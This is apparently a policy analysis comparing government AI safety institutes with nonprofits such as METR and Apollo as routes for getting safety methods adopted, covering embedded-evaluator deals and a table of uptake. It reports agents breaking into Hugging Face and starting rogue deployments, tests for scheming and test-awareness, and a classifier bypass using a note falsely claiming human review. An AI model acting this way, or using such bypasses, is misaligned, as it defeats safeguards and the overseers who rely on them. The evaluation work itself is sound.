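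There is little evidence that OpenAI kept using the training. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) called it "an early method". OpenAI's later *How we measure alignment* concerns testing, so it does not show whether the training continued. The uptake therefore counts as "tried". The training technique was OpenAI's own, and Apollo's main contribution was the tests.

Apollo's tests have lasted better. Apollo tested o1 for scheming before OpenAI released it in 2024, and tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026. OpenAI and Apollo have also continued to study models that recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI has since reported that, surprisingly, models that think a lot about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. It also found that models that did better in the tests tended to do better in real use, so the tests still helped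 it compare models.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outsiders far more access by committing the company to embedding independent evaluators. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for an extended period and see its internal systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

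Evaluators had been asking for this for years. Until recently they often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company before its release, and the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. METR had made a similar argument in January 2025, but a promise came only 20 months later, after the Hugging Face incident.

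Within a week, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It states that evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and take no payment that depends on their findings. OpenAI published its own principles four days later. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), these included time for the company to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That seems reasonable as long as the delay has a limit.

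Editorial control was the hardest point, because the details of how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

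The same month, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called mishandling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, so the firings could hurt embedded work even if OpenAI was justified.

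### Who got in, and on what terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio, a nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic had earlier announced Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company.

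OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, while Goodfire is a company. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and says OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Time | Main limits |
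|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly undermine their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, six people | OpenAI chooses the employees Apollo may speak to, and can withhold material for security or to protect its intellectual property |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
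| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring | Not announced | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not announced | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce discloses the terms of its work with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce controls its report but has to let OpenAI request redactions. The announcement also says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. The most worrying term is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, because an internal model did most of the damage in July. If Transluce found something similar, it could tell the safety committee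 of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gets the full report, but not the public.

Apollo negotiated better protection for its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain its limits as essential. The right is useful, but readers who learn that Apollo had to leave out evidence still will not know what it was.

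The pilot also uses a method from Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposed on 30 September that evaluators test specific safety claims made by a developer. Seven weeks later, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo check four such claims. But OpenAI had published its own safety-case guidelines two days before Apollo's proposal, so the idea may have come from either side.

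Critics thought OpenAI had broken its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Korbak called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Thezvi was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily invited credible groups, but agreed that the terms fell short of the pledge.

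The fairest comparison is with earlier practice. Six people working for four months is far more than three people working for six days, and Apollo can examine training as well as a finished model. But OpenAI's assessors still work within limits that OpenAI sets. Anthropic has published less detail about METR's terms, so its arrangement, which appears better, is harder to check.

By early December 2026, METR had been working under Anthropic's new arrangement for about seven weeks, and Transluce was due to start six weeks at OpenAI, running into January. Transluce has promised to publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it intends to return in early 2027 with deeper access. Apollo's four months will end in March 2027 at the earliest.

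## The argument that state institutes are more effective than nonprofits

METR and Apollo now work inside the same companies that send their models to AISI and CAISI, so a researcher with a new method can choose whom to approach. The case for choosing a state institute has five premises:

1. Developers give state institutes deeper access than they give nonprofits.
2. The institutes hold knowledge that nonprofits lack, such as intelligence on threats.
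3. Developers act more readily on a government's findings.
4. The institutes do not need developers' money or goodwill.
5. The institutes last, and they can turn a method into a standard.

The argument's conclusion is therefore that state institutes are better than nonprofits at getting methods to developers. "Better" must mean that developers adopt the methods more fully, or that the methods reach more developers, than they would through a nonprofit.

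The first four premises could all be true of an institute that only reported bugs. Access, secret knowledge and a developer's attention help testers find weaknesses and get them fixed, but only the fifth premise is directly about methods. Someone who accepts all five still needs another reason to think that an institute that is good at testing also teaches developers its tests.

### What governments do in other industries

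In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined nine existing auditing regimes to consider whether governments should test advanced AI themselves or leave testing to private auditors. Eight of the regimes were American and one was European, and they covered fields such as aviation, accounting and medical software. In aviation, public officials help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

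From these cases they drew a three-step method for choosing auditors. A government first asks how critical an audit is, which depends on how severe and uncertain the risks are, how sensitive the information is, and how much it costs to verify the company's claims. A public body, or an auditor appointed by one, should carry out critical audits. For the rest, the government asks who has the staff, skills and access to do them efficiently, which favours private firms when there are many audits and little secret information. It then picks the auditors whose strengths fit the answers to these two questions.

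By this logic, public bodies should run the AI tests that concern national security and need more than ordinary access to a model. Private auditors under public supervision could run standard benchmarks and do most reviews of a company's governance and security. Stein and colleagues think a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditors if AI remains risky and a few companies dominate it. AISI, with just over 100 technical staff, is approaching that scale, but CAISI is nowhere near it.

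The conclusion depends a lot on how dangerous AI is. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on factors such as potential harm, secrecy and market concentration. Financial securities monitoring averaged 1.5 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Their range for AI was 1.7 to 2.86, which covers nearly all of the span between those two.

The paper also gives the argument less support than its recommendation suggests. Stein and colleagues described who does the auditing in the nine regimes and assumed that audits work when the auditor suits the conditions, but they did not measure whether any of the regimes worked. The private auditors they worried about are mostly firms that the audited company selects, and these firms may go easy on a client to be hired again. METR takes no fees, so it doesn't have that incentive. Stein and colleagues say that their category of publicly appointed auditors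 could be widened to include civil society groups, which would put METR in the same category as AISI.

### Access

In 2025 the institutes had the best access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which describes the field as of December 2025, reports that most outside evaluators could only send a model text and read its replies. Its examples of deeper access, such as seeing a model's reasoning or a company's internal documents, came from work with government institutes.

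Developers had a sensible reason for this. A company that hands over an unprotected model has to trust the recipient's security, and a small nonprofit may be an easier target than a government. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to get internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it has since spent more on security. But AISI had a worse incident in July, when agents in its tests acted against real targets on the internet. METR's initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of anything similar.

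By the end of 2026, the premise no longer held for METR, the leading nonprofit. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Neither institute is known to have staff inside a developer on such terms.

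Someone defending the premise could reasonably say that METR is an exception. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, conducts narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. So AISI probably has better access than most nonprofits, but a researcher choosing a channel needs only one nonprofit with good access.

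Different methods also need different kinds of access. METR's team can read internal records and talk to employees, which would suit a method for catching an agent that hides what it is doing. AISI has seen classifier scores and prototype filters, which would suit a method for detecting disguised requests.

The British and American institutes differ here too. CAISI can test models in classified settings, and no foreign government can cut off its access to American developers. AISI reportedly lost access to new models for 17 days at the US government's request. METR, an American organisation, started work inside Anthropic the month AISI regained access. A British nonprofit would be about as exposed as AISI, however, because the June export order covered foreign nationals regardless of employer.

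### Secret knowledge

Anthropic supported the second premise in 2025, when it wrote that governments bring "deep expertise" in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how). CAISI can call on weapons specialists from other agencies, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design of AISI's hardest cyber test. A nonprofit could not ask an intelligence service where amateurs usually fail when making a nerve agent.

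Yet the fixes that companies have described seem to have needed very little secret knowledge. A note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content got past Anthropic's early classifiers. Finding that trick took ingenuity and patience but did not require a security clearance. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, which academics study openly. AISI built its hardest cyber test with a private security firm.

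The public record is a poor sample, though. If an intelligence agency's information led a company to block certain chemistry questions, neither the company nor the agency would publish the details. An institute can also use secret knowledge without revealing it, by telling the developer to refuse a certain kind of request but not why.

But an instruction like that is a finding rather than a method. The developer's engineers can apply it to today's model, but without understanding the reason for it, they can't work out which requests the next model should refuse. The knowledge is valuable because it is secret, but the secrecy also makes it hard to pass on. Secret knowledge is therefore a good reason to want institutes to test models, but a weaker reason to expect them to pass methods from outside research to developers.

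This premise is strongest for CAISI, which concentrates on hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. AISI also works on alignment and control. Intelligence agencies have no special knowledge of these fields, and METR, Apollo and Redwood were working on them before AISI existed.

The institutes and the nonprofits also hire from the same small group of people. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. It cites other researchers' warning that shared social circles and similar ideas about AI risk could produce an ideological "monoculture". Some of AISI's senior technical staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and would presumably have brought the same knowledge to METR if they had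 joined it instead.

### Whether developers act on what they hear

Within one business day, OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic redesigned a safeguard after government testers beat it. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that outside assessment leads developers to fix problems, and it cites the institutes' tests as its example.

A comparison with METR seems at first to favour the institutes. In May 2026 METR's *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without their operators' permission, but not to make them very robust. OpenAI was one of the four participating companies, and its agents broke into Hugging Face two months after the report.

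But METR's report was a warning about what might happen, while CAISI's was a working attack on a released product. Any competent company would hurry to fix a flaw that let strangers take over its customers' sessions, whoever reported it. AISI did not act on the general warning either, since it let agents in its own tests access the internet that July. OpenAI may also have responded to METR's report in ways that it did not disclose and that were not enough.

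Capability thresholds, the method that reached the highest degree of uptake at several developers, came from METR, a nonprofit with no authority. Governments helped the thresholds spread by pressing companies to publish safety policies. So government backing probably makes developers act more readily, but in this case the pressure came from ministers, and the institutes' testers had little to do with it.

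The two governments have very different amounts of power over companies. CEPA, a think tank, points out that AISI cannot impose decisions on them. The US government can, as its June export order to Anthropic showed. No nonprofit could compel a company in this way. But the order removed a product from sale without giving Anthropic a new way to test one, and no public evidence connects CAISI to the order.

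Apollo Research wrote in September 2026 that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions about developing frontier models. The same concern applies to the institutes, since no developer has publicly said that an institute's finding delayed a launch.

### Money and goodwill

The premise that state institutes don't depend on developers' money or goodwill is true only of money. Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, so a developer cannot cut their budgets. But both institutes depend on developers' goodwill for access to every unreleased model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri say of AISI.

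Funding also distinguishes the institutes more from contractors than from METR. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. The nonprofits in Anthropic's planned pilots were to use their own funding. METR accepts free tokens from developers, so it also depends on them, though less than a paid contractor does.

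Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, offer a good way to judge how much smaller. They think independent evaluation needs three things: freedom to choose methods and report findings, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep testing over time. They treat a charitable grant as a resource the evaluator controls while the money lasts, but credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. On this view, the $400,000 of tokens that METR used to investigate OpenAI's agents left it partly dependent on OpenAI. But a developer can also withdraw access to an unreleased model, and AISI and CAISI need that access as much as METR does.

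Adan and colleagues also found that state institutes do not always control the tests they take part in. They classified the roles of all ten members of the institutes' international network in its three published joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and Britain, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any models. Britain's independence in these exercises probably comes more from its money and engineers than from its status as a government.

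The institutes' public funding exposes them to a different kind of pressure. CAISI stopped publishing assessments of named models in June because White House officials told it to. Nonprofits face restrictions too. METR says that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has the best record of publishing criticism without losing access. In September it published an unfavourable finding about GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI still gave it access to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Similarly, METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in May and got better access in October.

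The British institute does have an advantage in scale. Apollo's leaders have spent much of their time raising money, whereas AISI can plan around a budget of tens of millions of pounds. A few rich donors could match CAISI's $10 million a year.

### Lasting and setting standards

It is too early to claim that the institutes last. AISI opened in November 2023, and METR became independent the next month. CAISI lost two directors in 2026 and has renegotiated its agreements with developers to suit a new president. Good work does not necessarily protect a public body either, since Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment even though the office was respected.

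The better case is that a standard can outlast the body that wrote it. Kalkar and colleagues describe several American laws and bills that could make testing a legal requirement. Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would have CAISI license private organisations to audit frontier models for catastrophic risks twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in July, would make the Commerce Department responsible for licensing and ask CAISI to develop evaluation frameworks and standards. As of October 2026, neither federal proposal was law.

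If either passed, CAISI could write a test that every large developer must pass, which METR cannot do. Many of these bills also rely on existing guidance because there are no agreed standards for AI yet, so a voluntary document could become binding when a law refers to it. Stein and colleagues found some precedent in aviation, medical devices and nuclear cybersecurity, where public bodies learned from years of access to companies, wrote more standardised guidelines and were eventually able to pass some of the auditing to private firms.

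However, Congress may not pass the bills, and the drafts have a narrow focus. Kalkar and colleagues object that the drafts are built around frontier companies and catastrophic risks, so developers' priorities shape what counts as good evidence. The bills would do little for a hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot works safely on its wards. A poorly chosen standard could also make companies keep running an outdated test, since it would be harder for an institute to withdraw a legal requirement than for METR to revise a blog post.

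Britain is further from binding standards because AISI has no legal basis for imposing any. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for British firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service certify those firms. This would improve the testers but would not oblige OpenAI or Google to adopt anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the plan would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate.

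So this premise describes only a possibility for now. If it came true, it would matter more than the others, because a method written into law applies even to companies that would never invite METR in.

### Dividing the work

Most published positions favour some division of labour but differ on who should do what. Stein and colleagues would give the most sensitive model tests to public bodies. *Frontier AI Auditing* would have private auditors do most of the work, including work that needs deep access, while governments accredit them and punish negligence. It argues that most governments have trouble hiring and keeping enough experts and adapting quickly to new models. It also favours spreading oversight of AI across more than one institution.

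They disagree mainly about whether a private body can hold dangerous information safely. If METR or a private auditor could obtain clearances and protect a model with its safeguards removed, there would be much less reason for governments to do the testing. The Federation of American Scientists paper recommends a compromise, using federally funded research centres as assessors, since they are already equipped for secret work. AISI's experience in July suggests that government ownership alone does not make testing safe.

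The other disagreement is about expertise, and the two institutes provide opposite evidence. AISI has hired over 100 technical staff on government pay, which is more than *Frontier AI Auditing* would lead one to expect from a government, but CAISI's staff is shrinking, as the paper would predict.

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that different kinds of testing complement one another. Its examples were public bug bounties, which produce many varied reports, and specialist teams, which find subtle attacks. It did not mention nonprofits, but its later choices fit this idea, as it now uses METR for broad risk assessment, SecureBio for biology and Accenture for embedded work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments validate safety claims, guard against blind spots and increase transparency. A nonprofit could do all three as well as a government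 could.

Developers benefit from having many testers because each finds something the others miss. But having many also lets a company that dislikes one tester's terms go to another, so neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's statement should count as neutral evidence on how to divide the work.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and US nonprofits, and can no longer take early access for granted. They propose that AISI do more work that doesn't depend on it. They think AISI could be an "honest broker" on technical subjects such as verification and how to identify and trace AI agents, because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers.

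This is plausible for talks between governments, where neutrality is useful, although AISI's dependence on American companies and on Washington's permission might make Chinese officials doubt its neutrality. The argument is less convincing for the relationship between researchers and developers, since Anthropic does not need a neutral country to introduce it to a student in Leeds.

The work of state institutes and nonprofits already overlaps somewhat. METR published its red-teaming of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring in March 2026, and four months later AISI described what it had learned from attacking companies' internal monitors. Having both attack the same kind of monitor gives developers a second opinion on a safeguard that no customer can test, though it may be wasteful. Developers would lose that second opinion if every method of this kind went through one channel.

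### The record so far

The table lists the main methods and findings whose path to a developer is at least partly public. The "Channel" column shows who brought each one to the developer. Where possible, the time runs from the first public proposal or report to the first public sign of uptake.

| Method or finding | Origin | Channel | Developer | Time taken | Degree of uptake | Source of the evidence |
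|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting poisoned documents instead of percentages | Turing Institute and AISI researchers | Joint research with AISI | Anthropic | Not public | Tried | The joint paper |
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | CAISI | OpenAI | One business day | Changed one system | OpenAI |
| Jailbreaks of biological safeguards | AISI | AISI | OpenAI | Weeks to months in 2025 | Changed one system | OpenAI |
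| Attack that encoded harmful conversations | AISI or CAISI | AISI or CAISI | Anthropic | Not public | Changed one system | Anthropic |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs | Its lead inventor at Google, publication at Meta | Google and Meta | About a year | Tried | The developers' papers |
| Stronger agent hijacking tests | CAISI | Publication | None known | None known | None known | None |
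| Safety cases | Nuclear power and other industries | Unclear | OpenAI | 25 months after AISI took them up | Tried, and close to written policy | OpenAI |
| Capability thresholds | METR, then ARC Evals | METR, with pressure from governments | Anthropic, then OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Months at Anthropic, about a year at Google DeepMind | Written into published policies | The policies themselves |
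| Time horizon | METR | METR | OpenAI | Five months | Acknowledged | OpenAI's system card |
| Outside review of risk reports | METR | METR | Anthropic | Not public | Used routinely | METR |
| Tests for covert behaviour | Apollo | Apollo | OpenAI | Not public | Tried | OpenAI and Apollo |

Going by the table, the institutes have the best record of changing a particular product, and METR has the best record of changing companies' recurring practices. CAISI got the fastest result and METR the widest. The table is weak evidence that developers should send their filters to governments and their policies to nonprofits, though that may be good advice.

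The comparison depends on what companies choose to disclose. The three systems that the table lists as changed through the institutes are there because OpenAI or Anthropic chose to describe them in September 2025. The institutes' record would look much weaker without those disclosures, and might look much stronger if the companies had described everything. METR's successes are easier to see because it can publish its own reviews, whereas almost none of CAISI's record since June 2026 is public.

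Developers also bring the two channels different problems. They asked the institutes to break filters, and a broken filter has an obvious fix. They asked METR whether an argument about risk was sound, and a company can respond to criticism by rewriting the argument, collecting better evidence or disagreeing. Comparing how quickly the two channels get results would be fair only if both worked on the same kind of problem. The closest case is the monitors that METR and AISI have both attacked, but neither body is publicly known to have changed a developer's monitoring.

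Several rows would be different without one of the channels. Capability thresholds came from METR but spread with help from governments. AISI paid for some of Apollo's early work on deception. Nonprofits use AISI's Inspect software, and AISI has asked METR to review its July incident. If AISI closed, some of the nonprofits' results would also be lost, and a tally that credited each success to one body would hide this.

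The table also lists almost no failures. Developers presumably ignore most of the methods they receive from outside, without publishing lists of them. If an institute had one method adopted out of 50 it offered, and METR had one adopted out of two, METR would be the better channel for a researcher, but the table would show one success for each. OpenAI and Anthropic also account for most of the rows. They are the developers most willing to work with outsiders, so the table can't show whether a government would do better than a nonprofit with a reluctant company.

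### The same method through three channels

Suppose the Leeds student has finished her technique for spotting split questions and gives it to AISI, CAISI or METR, which then takes it to Anthropic. The year, the code, the paper and Anthropic's engineers are the same whichever she chooses.

The first difference would be whether anyone took an interest. AISI has grant schemes for outsiders and a team that works on safeguards, so her email would probably reach the right person. CAISI would want to know how the technique helps against hacking or weapons, which she could easily explain, but it has few staff to read her email. METR mostly studies what AI agents do on their own, so it might refer her to someone else. This initial response could decide whether the method is used at all.

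Next, somebody would have to test the student's technique, which has to judge whether a series of innocent questions adds up to a recipe. This needs a chemist or a biologist who knows which details matter. The institutes have such people or can borrow them from other agencies, while METR would probably need SecureBio's help. The test also needs realistic conversations. AISI's testers could invent them, as they invent attacks on filters, whereas METR's team works with Anthropic's internal tools and might be able to see how the company's real monitoring behaves. The institutes are better placed to test the technique if it works as well on invented conversations as on real ones, and METR is better placed if it doesn't.

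Anthropic's engineers would then have to want the student's technique. A message from a government might get it onto their agenda sooner, but after that they would care about how many dangerous users it catches and how many innocent chemistry students it flags, and those numbers don't depend on who brought it to them. A colleague in the building who could answer questions and help fix the code might help more than an official letter. But an institute can work closely with engineers too, as AISI did in its weekly meetings with OpenAI in 2025, so this difference depends more on how often people meet than on who employs them.

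Money would make little difference. Anthropic does not pay AISI, CAISI or METR for their work, although METR uses its tokens.

Adan and colleagues' condition of continuity would matter when Anthropic trained its next model. METR could rerun the technique if its arrangement with Anthropic continued, CAISI could if it still had the staff, and AISI could unless Washington asked Anthropic to hold the model back. If the channel had closed, the student would find it hard to deliver an ordinary update to her code, so she would do well to get Anthropic to run the technique itself.

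The three organizations might differ most in what happened to the technique outside Anthropic. AISI could release it in Inspect, where Google, Meta and smaller companies could try it. METR could publish its results without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions, and it already has contacts at several developers. CAISI could put the technique into federal guidance, which might one day become law, or the security agencies could classify it, and the student might never learn what became of it.

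Whether the student needs a state institute depends on her method. If her technique relied on a list of precursor chemicals that only weapons inspectors know, she would need to work with a government, and she would probably have needed a clearance to write it. If she had instead found a way to notice that an agent was hiding its work from its supervisors, METR's staff at Anthropic would probably be more useful to her than either government's secret information.
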